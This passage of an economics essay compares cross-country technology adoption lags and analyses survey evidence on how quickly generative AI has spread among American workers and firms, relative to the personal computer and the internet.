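The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened over time. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and the lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950. If that is right, neither computers nor postwar globalisation can have started the acceleration. Comin and Hobijn did not try to explain it, but they pointed out that it can't continue forever, because the lag would eventually reach zero.

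Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, extended this line of work in 2026. They studied 31 technologies, including wind and solar power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The average lag over all technologies and countries was 41 years. The table shows the average lag for ten of the technologies and the date from which the study counts it. The last column shows the lag that the study's trend line, explained below, gives for an invention of that date.

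| Technology | Counted from | Average lag (years) | Lag on the trend line (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 122 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 111 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 12 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 10 |
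| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

The trend line is ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820). Because the equation uses the logarithm of the lag, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. A technology invented a century later has a lag about a third as long (e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33). At that rate the lag halves every 62 years but never reaches zero.

The line gives 14 years for personal computers, the same as the average in the table, and is within about 8% for spindles and ships. It is far off for 4G, and for solar power and electric cars, which took much longer than other inventions of their time. It accounts for just under half of the variation in the logarithm of the lags. A technology's date of invention is therefore only a rough guide to how soon it will arrive, and its cost and the equipment it needs can easily matter more.

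The adoption lag shortened most in poorer countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 1.22% shorter in developing economies and 0.68% shorter in advanced ones, or 70% and 49% shorter over a century. In Comin and Hobijn's estimates, steamships reached Sub-Saharan Africa 24 years later than they reached the average country and telephones 10 years later, but the newest technologies arrived only one or two years later.

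### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Incomes in rich and poor countries have moved apart over the last two centuries, which is puzzling if new technologies reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, proposed that the reason is how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives. They extended the method for estimating arrival to measure the curve's height (A in the equation above), adjusted for income and the date of arrival. Later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down.

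Comin and Mestieri applied this to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Differences between countries in when a technology arrived had narrowed, but differences in how intensively they used it had widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, non-Western countries' use of it was 0.5% lower relative to the West, which adds up to about 39% over a century. The ratio of Western to non-Western income grew from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, a 3.9-fold increase. In a model of economic growth based on the estimated trends in arrival and intensity, the ratio grew 2.9-fold. Slow arrival accounted for much of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use for the divergence in the twentieth.

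Comin and Mestieri mention several possible reasons why poorer countries use technologies less, but do not claim to know the cause. The reasons include taxes, political resistance from interest groups, expensive credit and missing complements, such as roads for cars and trucks. Roads seem to be a good example, since in Fink and colleagues' data the average country used spindles 86% as intensively as the advanced economies but cars only 24% as intensively. A spinning mill can run at full capacity in a country with few other modern industries, whereas cars need roads, fuel stations and many people who can afford them.

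Comin and Mestieri report that non-Western countries use technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones, and Fink and colleagues report 53% for developing compared with advanced economies. These figures probably understate the gap, because both averages appear to include the rich countries themselves, which count as 100% by definition. Leaving them out lowers the figures to about 36% and 43%.

The evidence that digital technology has ended the divergence in use is weak. Fink and colleagues also report that the gap has closed, and even reversed, for mobile networks, with intensity in developing economies at 110% of the advanced level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. But these series count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who own no phone, so they can't show that poorer countries use the technology more. The internet series counts actual users, and there the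 average country was at 44% of the advanced level.

### How much of the acceleration is real?

Of Fink and colleagues' 2,233 estimates, 1,275 (57%) passed their own checks. They rejected an estimate if it was statistically imprecise or if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Estimates passed for 63 of 64 countries for personal computers, but for 49 of 139 for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G. The average lags for different technologies therefore cover different sets of countries, which may explain some of the change from one technology to the next.

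Many estimates fail because the records begin after the early, curved part of a country's adoption history. Use is by then rising in a nearly straight line, which is consistent with almost any date of arrival. The 2G data, for example, begin in 2000, nine years after the first network opened in Finland.

A late start to the records can also distort the estimates that pass. The term ln(t − T) is defined only if T is earlier than t, so the method can never date a technology's arrival later than the start of a country's data. Many estimates seem to have hit this limit. The 4G data begin three years after the date from which the study counts, and the median lag is 3 years. For 2G both numbers are 9, and for electric cars both are 37. For tractors, the median lag of 69 years, counted from 1892, gives 1961, the year the United Nations' farm statistics begin. In these cases the estimate may reflect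 when record-keeping started more than when the technology arrived. The study also has 4G data for only 54 of its 139 countries. If most of the missing countries got 4G late, the true average is longer than 2 years.

The dates of invention are debatable too, and the choices tend to exaggerate the speed-up. The study dates steamships from a patent, solar power from a laboratory cell and personal computers from 1973, four years before the first mass-market models. But it dates 2G, 3G and 4G from the day a company opened a network to the public, after engineers had spent years on the design. Each generation also upgraded an existing service, with masts, companies and customers already in place. The study dates electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. An earlier date would more than double their lag of 37 years.

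Comin and Mestieri, like Fink and colleagues, selected major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted, which leaves out inventions that failed or that only a few countries took up. This makes technologies in general look more successful than they are. It also makes recent technologies seem to spread faster, because a study with data up to 2023 can include a slow technology from 1850 but not an equally slow one from 2000, which has hardly begun to spread. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that they assume their 25 technologies are representative of all those invented in the period.

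Fink and colleagues find that the lag shortened by 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990, six times the earlier rate. This result comes entirely from three generations of mobile network, so it has all the problems of those data and can't support a general law about recent technology. The paper's abstract also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000. The table is a better guide, because the only two such technologies in the data are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years.

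The longer trend is more believable. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in Comin and Hobijn's sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. No reasonable change to the dates of invention would remove so large a difference. New technologies very probably reach most countries sooner than they did in the nineteenth century, but the data do not justify a figure as precise as 67% a century.

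However, even a perfectly measured adoption lag covers only the time until a technology arrives, and most of the waiting can come afterwards. These studies date electricity from Pearl Street, so it reached the United States with no lag, but most American farms then waited more than half a century for it. In Esposito and Zhang's comparison of American homes, electricity reached about two-fifths of them 26 years after a line began carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896. The personal computer reached the same share 22 years after the first mass-market models, only slightly faster even though nobody had to build a power grid for it. Electricity took 40 years if counted from Pearl Street, and the computer took 28 if counted from the first microprocessor in 1971.

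The internet took only five years to spread, counting from its commercial opening in 1995, or 17 counting from the 1983 technical standard that Fink and colleagues treat as its invention. It was by far the fastest of the three on either count, but it also required the least of new users, most of whom already had a telephone line and a computer. By 2003, 62% of households owned a computer and 55% were online, so the internet had reached almost nine in ten of the homes equipped for it and could not spread much further until more people bought computers.

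## How many people and firms use language models, and how much?

In 2022, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, according to a census survey cited in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Nearly all of them could therefore use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it. By May 2026, 62% of this age group used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, which the same three economists run. Other American figures range from 2 or 3%, for households that pay for a subscription, to 75%, for adults who have ever tried generative AI. The figures differ mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and defined use differently. Even so, workers use generative AI in only about 6% of their working hours.

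### The Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey began in 2020 as an online survey modeled on the Current Population Survey, the government survey that tracked computers and the internet at work. Each quarter, the survey company Qualtrics collects answers from about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, drawn from a panel of about 15 million people who are paid to fill in questionnaires. Each completed survey costs $5.50, and the respondent receives 30 to 50% of that, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* Qualtrics drops people who answer in less than half the median time or won't promise to give their best answers, and its staff usually remove about a tenth of the responses as suspicious.

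The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so Bick, Blandin and Deming weight the answers. In the second half of 2024, for example, 11.7% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, compared with 15.0% of the population, so each young respondent had to count as about 1.28 people. Correcting for age can make the sample less representative in education or income. The procedure, called raking, therefore adjusts each characteristic in turn and repeats the adjustments until they all match the population. The economists match 48 characteristics and combinations of characteristics, including occupation, and describe the method in the appendix to the final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

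Weighting can't correct for differences between panel members and other people of the same age, education and occupation, and people who join online panels may well be keener on new technology. The best check is a Pew Research Center survey that sampled people by postal address and included those without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents under 65 had used ChatGPT. In the second half of that year, 29% of Bick and colleagues' respondents reported using it. Use was growing between the two surveys, so the online panel does not seem to have overstated use by much, at least at that stage.

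In October 1984, government interviewers asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues copied the question almost word for word: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also ask about use outside the job. Before either question, they explain what generative AI is, naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it. Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because people whose word processor suggests AI-written phrases may not think of themselves as using AI. That is reasonable for this source of error, but a panel unusually keen on AI would raise the figures.

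The table shows the results so far, in per cent. The first row comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and the second from their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

| | Aug 2024 | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
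| Adults aged 18–64 using it at all | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| Employed adults using it for work | 33.3 | 31.0 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 45.2 |

The dip in use at work in November 2024 may be due to chance. Each wave includes only about 3,500 workers, and two samples of that size can differ by two points even if the true rate of use has not changed.

A February 2025 draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, reported that 39.6% of adults used generative AI, combining surveys from August and November 2024. The published version gives 45% for late 2024. The 2024 surveys first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions. In August 2025, the researchers tested the effect of this by randomly assigning some respondents to the old order and asking the others first whether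 they used it. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share in each group used it, so the old order must have missed users as well as non-users. Some people may have said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

Scaling 39.6% up by 88.4/79.6 gives 44%, and the full adjustment added five to six points. The adjustment assumes that the bias was as large in 2024 as in 2025. To support this, Bick and colleagues report that 79.4% of respondents had heard of generative AI in August 2024, almost the same as in the old-order group a year later. But their draft put awareness in 2024 at 74.5%, so the size of the correction is somewhat uncertain.

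### Other counts of people

About half of American adults have used a chatbot at least once, according to Pew. That is lower than the Real-Time Population Survey's 62%, even though it includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. But Pew's figure also includes adults aged 65 and over, whom the other survey leaves out, and it covers only chatbots, which are one kind of generative AI.

The highest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies and so has an interest in high numbers. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reports surveys by the polling company Morning Consult in which 75% of adults had used generative AI at least once by November 2026, up from 45% two years earlier. CCIA's figure for use at work, 47% of workers, is close to the other source's.

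The polls differ on daily use. CCIA reports that 30% of adults use generative AI every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which collects results from several surveys, reports that nearly 90% of users use it every week but about a quarter use it every day. A quarter of the 62% of adults who use it is about 15% of adults, half of CCIA's figure. Six months of growth is unlikely to explain a doubling, so the polls probably differ in their samples or in how people were asked.

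Estimates of use at work also vary more than the agreement between CCIA and Bick and colleagues suggests. Stanford lists a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use recently fell, although Gallup also found it rising towards 50%. In a Federal Reserve report on American households in 2025, only one in four workers said they had used generative AI on the job in the previous month, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

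Companies' own counts are much larger because they cover the whole world. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and now counts more than a billion. These counts don't depend on users' memories, but a company can count accounts more reliably than it can count people, and it can't see who uses only a rival's product. Very few of these users pay. Only 2 to 3% of American households do, so payment records would miss nearly all the users that surveys find.

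### Counting firms

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks businesses about current conditions, including whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The full sample has 1.2 million businesses, of which 200,000 receive the survey each time (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

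Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, mainly because the Bureau asked a narrower question. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which excludes a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that this change raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17% almost immediately.

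Bick and four other economists wrote that article to explain why 35 to 40% of American workers seemed to use AI when only 5 to 7% of firms did. They used a European Union survey that asks firms which of eight AI technologies they use and what they use them for. Only 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. In the average European country, five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. The economists applied this pattern to the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Bureau changed its question, 17% of firms reported using AI. The old wording therefore explains a good part of the gap between workers and firms, but the economists' conclusion that the gap was "mostly illusory" seems too strong. They suggest that a list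 of technologies may remind firms of uses that a single general question doesn't.

A second reason for low figures is that the Bureau counts every firm once, whatever its size. Suppose a town has nine shops with two workers each and a factory with 200, and only 50 of the factory's workers use AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 23% of workers use it, and 92% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

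Firm size explains only part of the difference between surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. In a November 2025 survey of business leaders, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms that used language models. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* attributes the differences between such estimates mostly to the samples and to whether researchers count firms or workers. But counting by workers accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so the San Francisco Fed's other suggested explanations must also matter a good deal. Respondents may not know about all the AI use in their firm, may not mention minor uses, or may want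 to appear up to date. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), senior executives also reported high adoption, at 69% of firms across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

Ramp, a company that handles businesses' card payments and expenses, measures adoption by whether its customers pay AI companies. More than half did in September 2026. The data cover only Ramp's customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the figure as more than half of all businesses. They also leave out firms whose employees use only free tools or AI features built into other software. That omission should make Ramp's figure lower than the Census Bureau's, yet it is about twice as high, so Ramp's customers are presumably much more likely to use AI than the average business. Adoption among them is highest in software, publishing and finance,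 and lowest in hotels and restaurants.

Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20 to 23% of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to use it within six months, slightly below the 24.6% of October. The next figures may be harder to compare because, since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has been asking businesses under an executive order whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI.

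### Differences between countries

Surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms seemed for a time to put Europe ahead. In a St. Louis Fed article, Bick and the same four colleagues, who also wrote *Mind the Gap* (2026) on AI adoption in Europe and the United States, trace the contradiction to the Census Bureau's old question. It asked only about use in production. By that measure, 7% of American firms used AI in early 2025, compared with about 4% in the European Union, and only Austria and Sweden were ahead of the United States. Counting use for any purpose, the European average must have been roughly 20%, and the Dutch rate was about 34%. Bick and his colleagues attribute American workers' lead largely to the kinds of jobs people have and the way firms manage them.

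Less evidence exists for poorer countries. Senior executives in seven countries answered questions about their firms' use of AI between May and July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that adoption was highest in the United States and lowest in Mexico and South Africa, and that the executives expected these gaps to narrow. In India, Rutgers University's *Generative AI* project is asking 1,795 people the questions from the Real-Time Population Survey. Some interviews are face to face in rural areas, where an online panel could easily miss the people least likely to use AI.

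### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 to find out which work tasks people use generative AI for. They took the tasks from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists about 2,000 of them, from preparing research reports to driving trucks, and rates how important each is in every occupation. Because the full list was too long for workers to read, they asked for each worker's occupation and then showed the ten most important tasks in it. Workers marked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI marked the ones it regularly helped with.

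Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow." In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But only 40% of occupations have a majority of workers who use it, and fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who perform them. The highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using it for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. Use by occupation ranges from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers.

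In an occupation, 87% of workers can use AI even when no single task comes close to that share, because colleagues use it for different things. Suppose everyone in an occupation performs five tasks, and for each task, 40% of them use AI. If their choices for one task were unrelated to their choices for another, 0.6^5, or about 8%, would use it for none of the five, and the other 92% would be users. In reality, some people use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing, which lowers the share of users, but it can still be far above 40%.

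These rates can also be used to test the exposure estimates, which score how useful AI could be for each job. Depending on which estimate is used, the estimates explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61%, but only 17% use AI, probably because they handle confidential records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted rate. Rates for individual occupations are rough, however, because the study includes some with as few as 20 respondents.

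Even among people who do very similar work, some use AI for many tasks and others for none. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Experience seems to matter more, since people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that people will use AI for more tasks as they learn. The people who started earlier may instead be enthusiasts who would have used AI for more tasks anyway. But people whose jobs are well suited to AI are also more likely to use it outside work, which fits the idea that they learn to use it at work and then find other uses for it.

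So far, AI use at work has grown mainly because more people use it, rather than because each person uses it more. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The first share grew by 39% and the second by 54%, so hours per user grew by only about a tenth (1.54 / 1.39 = 1.11), although FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily". Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours among people who use AI at work have been flat since November 2024. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

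### Fitting a curve to the figures

The logistic formula that Griliches used for hybrid corn can be used to estimate how fast generative AI is spreading from the overall figures, 45% in August 2024 and 62% in May 2026. If everyone eventually uses it, the ceiling K is 100%, and ln(share / (K − share)) rises from ln(45/55), or −0.20, to ln(62/38), or 0.49. That is 0.69 in 1.75 years, so b, the rise per year, is 0.39, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/0.39, or about 11 years. If use levels off at 75%, the two values are ln(45/30) and ln(62/13), b is 0.66, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes just under 7 years. The table also extends both curves backwards and forwards.

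| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption, b | 0.39 a year | 0.66 a year |
| Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | about 11 years | just under 7 years |
| Share using it when ChatGPT appeared, November 2022 | 30% | 25% |
| Share using it in November 2026 | 67% | 65% |
| Share using it in May 2028 | 78% | 71% |

Both curves imply that a quarter or more of adults already used generative AI in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the true share must have been close to zero. Use rose by about 45 percentage points in the first 21 months and by 17 in the next 21. A logistic curve that starts near zero rises slowly at first, but use grew quickly from the start because people could try ChatGPT immediately and for free, and a great many did. The 11 years and the 7 years therefore describe only how use has grown since 2024, and are not directly comparable with the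 four years that hybrid corn took in Iowa.

The data also can't settle the ceiling, since a logistic curve can pass exactly through two points whatever ceiling one chooses. The six surveys in between all fall below both curves, by up to two points for the ceiling of 100% and up to three for 75%, so they show no sign that use is levelling off and fit the higher ceiling only slightly better. But a survey's design can shift its result by a few points either way. The order in which Bick and colleagues asked their questions is enough to shorten the 11 years to about eight, if one uses the uncorrected 39.6% for 2024 and a ceiling of 100%. The two curves are less than two points apart for November 2026 and don't differ by as much as seven until the spring of 2028.

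## Have language models spread faster than earlier technologies?

Americans have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, on any comparable start dates. Whether they have also adopted it faster than the internet depends on the start dates chosen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, makes the usual claim that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, faster than either the computer or the internet. That is correct when counting from the release of ChatGPT, as the report does, but by then nearly all of ChatGPT's future American users already had the equipment to use it.

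### Counting from the first mass-market product

The best-known comparison is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Bick and colleagues count the years from each technology's first mass-market product. For the computer, they start with the IBM PC of August 1981, the first to sell more than a million units. For the internet, they start in April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. For generative AI, they start with ChatGPT, which they describe as the first such model that eventually sold a million subscriptions. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT and print its answers in an appendix.

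In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI at work or elsewhere. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and the computer took about twelve. Internet use was at 20% after two years, and computer use was at 20% after three years, the earliest point with data. The AI figure was later corrected to 45%, which widens its lead.

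Nearly all of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. In the 2025 draft, 27% of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% who used a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. Bick and colleagues therefore concluded in the draft that AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the computer had. In the published version, they conclude that it spread faster, after correcting for users whom the earlier order of two survey questions had missed. The correction put AI use at work in late 2024 at 31 to 33%. The lead at work was small, since it depended on this correction, but it has grown since.

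Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with a trend in household technologies, from electricity to the microwave oven. The time a new technology needed to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 around 2000. Extending that trend to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach a tenth of the population and 10.5 to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that a tenth of Americans were using ChatGPT every week just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later.

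The 30% figure is doubtful. Epoch AI estimated it from ChatGPT's worldwide user count and the American share of visits to its website. It implies that use tripled in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the Real-Time Population Survey, where use of any generative AI rose only from 46% to 52% between November 2024 and May 2025. The trend line also has a selection problem, which Epoch AI acknowledges, because it includes only technologies that reached 70% of homes and omits those that stalled. It also omits the internet because the data end in 2005. Still, ChatGPT reached a tenth of the population about six years ahead of the trend, and no plausible correction to the trend line would remove a gap of that size.

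### Counting from the first usable product

Esposito and Zhang use an earlier start date, that of a technology's first usable product. They place this stage between a breakthrough and a mass standard. For computing, the three stages were the microprocessor in 1971, the Apple II and two rivals in 1977, and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they were AlexNet, an image-recognition system, in 2012; GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in February 2019; and ChatGPT. ChatGPT came 3.7 years after GPT-2, close to the four years between the Apple II and the IBM PC.

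The table shows when each technology had reached a little under half of American workers, on both counts. All three percentages come from surveys that asked employed adults about use at work.

| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first mass-market product | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% (May 2026) | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 7 (GPT-2, 2019) |
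| Computer | 46% (1993) | 12 (IBM PC, 1981) | 16 (Apple II and rivals, 1977) |
| Internet | 42% (2001) | 6 (commercial opening, 1995) | 6 (commercial opening, 1995) |

AI is far ahead of the computer in both columns. It is also ahead when each is counted from its breakthrough, at 13.5 years from AlexNet compared with 22 from the microprocessor. AI looks as slow as the computer only if the count starts early for AI and late for the computer.

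The internet's pace was closer to AI's. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI reached 45% adoption in a little over half the time the internet took to reach 42%. Counting from GPT-2's release, AI took nearly seven years to pass 42%, which it did around the beginning of 2026. That was about half a year longer than the internet took, a small difference given the surveys' margins of error and the doubts about the internet's sudden jump in 2001. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but not without precedent.

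This conclusion depends on counting from GPT-2, which is an odd choice for a usable product. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text but could not reliably follow an instruction, and few people outside AI research had any use for it. An Apple II, by contrast, was a finished machine that its owner could program, play games on and soon use for accounts. Epoch AI considers it unreasonable to count from any language model before about 2020, because the early ones were so much less useful. Counting from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of that year, AI took about six years to reach 45% adoption, which puts it level with the internet or slightly ahead.

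The other problem is that Esposito and Zhang move the start dates of the computer and AI back to an early, limited product but leave the internet's at 1995. By then, researchers had been sending e-mail over the internet for years, and anyone with a connection had been able to browse the web since 1993 with Mosaic, the first popular browser. Counted from Mosaic's release, the internet took more than eight years to reach 42% of workers. Dating all three technologies the same way therefore puts AI ahead of the internet on the usable-product count too, but by about a year instead of by half.

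Almost every plantation in Mississippi is supposed to have had a cotton gin within five years of the first local copy, which would make the gin's spread as fast as that of any of the other technologies. That figure is only a rough impression, and it isn't comparable with the others because it counts only plantations, nearly all of which had cotton to clean. The AI figure counts every American worker, including truck drivers and cleaners, who have little use for a chatbot at work. A fairer comparison for the gin is an occupation whose main work suits AI. About 87% of computer and information research scientists used AI by the spring of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which is roughly the gin's pace.

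### Households, people, owners and users

Comparisons of home use are less reliable than comparisons of use at work, because the data on earlier technologies cover households, while the data on generative AI cover individual adults. Esposito and Zhang report that 39 to 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2's release. The internet reached that share of households about as quickly, but the computer and electricity each took more than 20 years.

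Counting individuals makes AI look less widespread than a household count would. A household counts as having the internet if any one member arranged it. Suppose every household has two adults and a quarter of all adults use AI. If the users were spread at random, 44% of households would contain at least one (1 − 0.75²). Users tend to live with other users, so the true share would be between 25% and 44%.

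Household figures for the older technologies also overstate their use, because they count households that had the technology or service, not people who used it. In 1984, 8% of American households had a computer, but only about 5% of adults used one outside work.

The other differences favour AI. A home with electric service used it every evening, while surveys count even the most occasional chatbot user. In 1997, two and a half years after the internet opened to commercial use, 18% of households had access, and they were normally paying for it. After more than three years, only 2 to 3% of American households pay for an AI subscription. By that measure AI has spread much more slowly than the internet did, though the measure is unfair to AI because ChatGPT has a free version and home internet access usually had none. Still, much of AI's lead consists of people who have never had to decide whether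 it was worth paying for.

The comparison by Bick and colleagues avoids the household problem because it counts individuals throughout. Its weakness is that the AI survey excludes people over 64, while the International Telecommunication Union's long internet series, which is partly estimated from subscriber numbers, covers all ages. Including older people would lower the AI figure, but not nearly enough to eliminate its three-year lead.

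The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the economy gradually, objects to counting users at all. In slides from 2025, he compares the 40% of adults who used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed". The estimate has since risen to about 6%, which is still low enough to make the number of users a poor measure of AI's importance. But these figures can't show that AI is spreading more slowly than the computer did, because the 1984 survey did not measure how much people used their computers.

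### Why it was so quick

Most explanations begin with cost. Early users of computers and the internet had to pay for equipment or a subscription, but ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Bick and colleagues consider this a likely reason AI spread so much faster outside work, where people pay for their own equipment.

AI also needed no new network. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming offered the "informed speculation" that computers and internet access were "base layers" on which AI could spread, so AI complements the internet. Some people could use AI without looking for it because companies had built it into existing software. In late 2024, 14% of adults used built-in AI such as Microsoft Copilot.

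The interface helped too. People can type or speak to a language model as they would to another person, whereas a new computer user in 1984 had to learn commands and often took a course. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes the speed of adoption to this ease of use, to existing digital infrastructure and to the usefulness of AI for many kinds of work. It adds that rapid improvement probably strengthened all three. The report also calls the speed "unprecedented", though Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and has a commercial interest in that claim.

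Employees could open a chatbot in a browser without asking their employer, whereas they had to wait for their employer to provide computers. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s. Employees who disliked their firm's document software signed up for Box themselves, and the firm's technology department often didn't know for a year or two. Such use without the firm's knowledge is probably one reason surveys of workers found so much more AI use than early surveys of firms did.

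AI has spread quickly partly because the computers and internet connections it relies on were already in place. Households bought computers during the 1980s and 1990s, and telephone and cable companies built faster connections in the years after that. The computer's twelve years and the internet's six include much of the wait for this equipment, while AI's three and a half include almost none. The closest precedents may be other software that people can install on a device they already own, which can spread extremely fast. Epoch AI notes that half of all eligible iPhones switched to a new version of Apple's operating system within about five weeks of its release.

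ChatGPT spread unusually fast even for software. It reached 100 million users in about two months, years sooner than Netflix or Instagram, and Epoch AI found only two products that may have grown faster. These were the game Pokémon Go, whose figure counts downloads rather than active users, and Threads, a social network that Meta launched for people who already had Instagram accounts. Thousands of other free services have been available on the same phones and network, but hardly any reached most American adults within four years. The network made AI's rapid spread possible, but people also had to find AI worth using.

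If the existing network matters this much, AI use should be lowest where the fewest people are connected. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that used Claude in proportion to that population would score 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These scores fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that connections explain the difference, because richer countries also have more office jobs and more people who can pay. Claude is also only one chatbot, and not the most popular.

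Low cost also makes AI's rapid adoption weaker evidence of its value than the same speed would have been for a machine that people had to buy. An employer who bought a computer for an employee in 1984 must have expected it to earn back a substantial sum, whereas a worker who opens a free chatbot need only expect to save a few minutes. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption rates at work do not imply that the two technologies are equally beneficial.

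### Who took it up first

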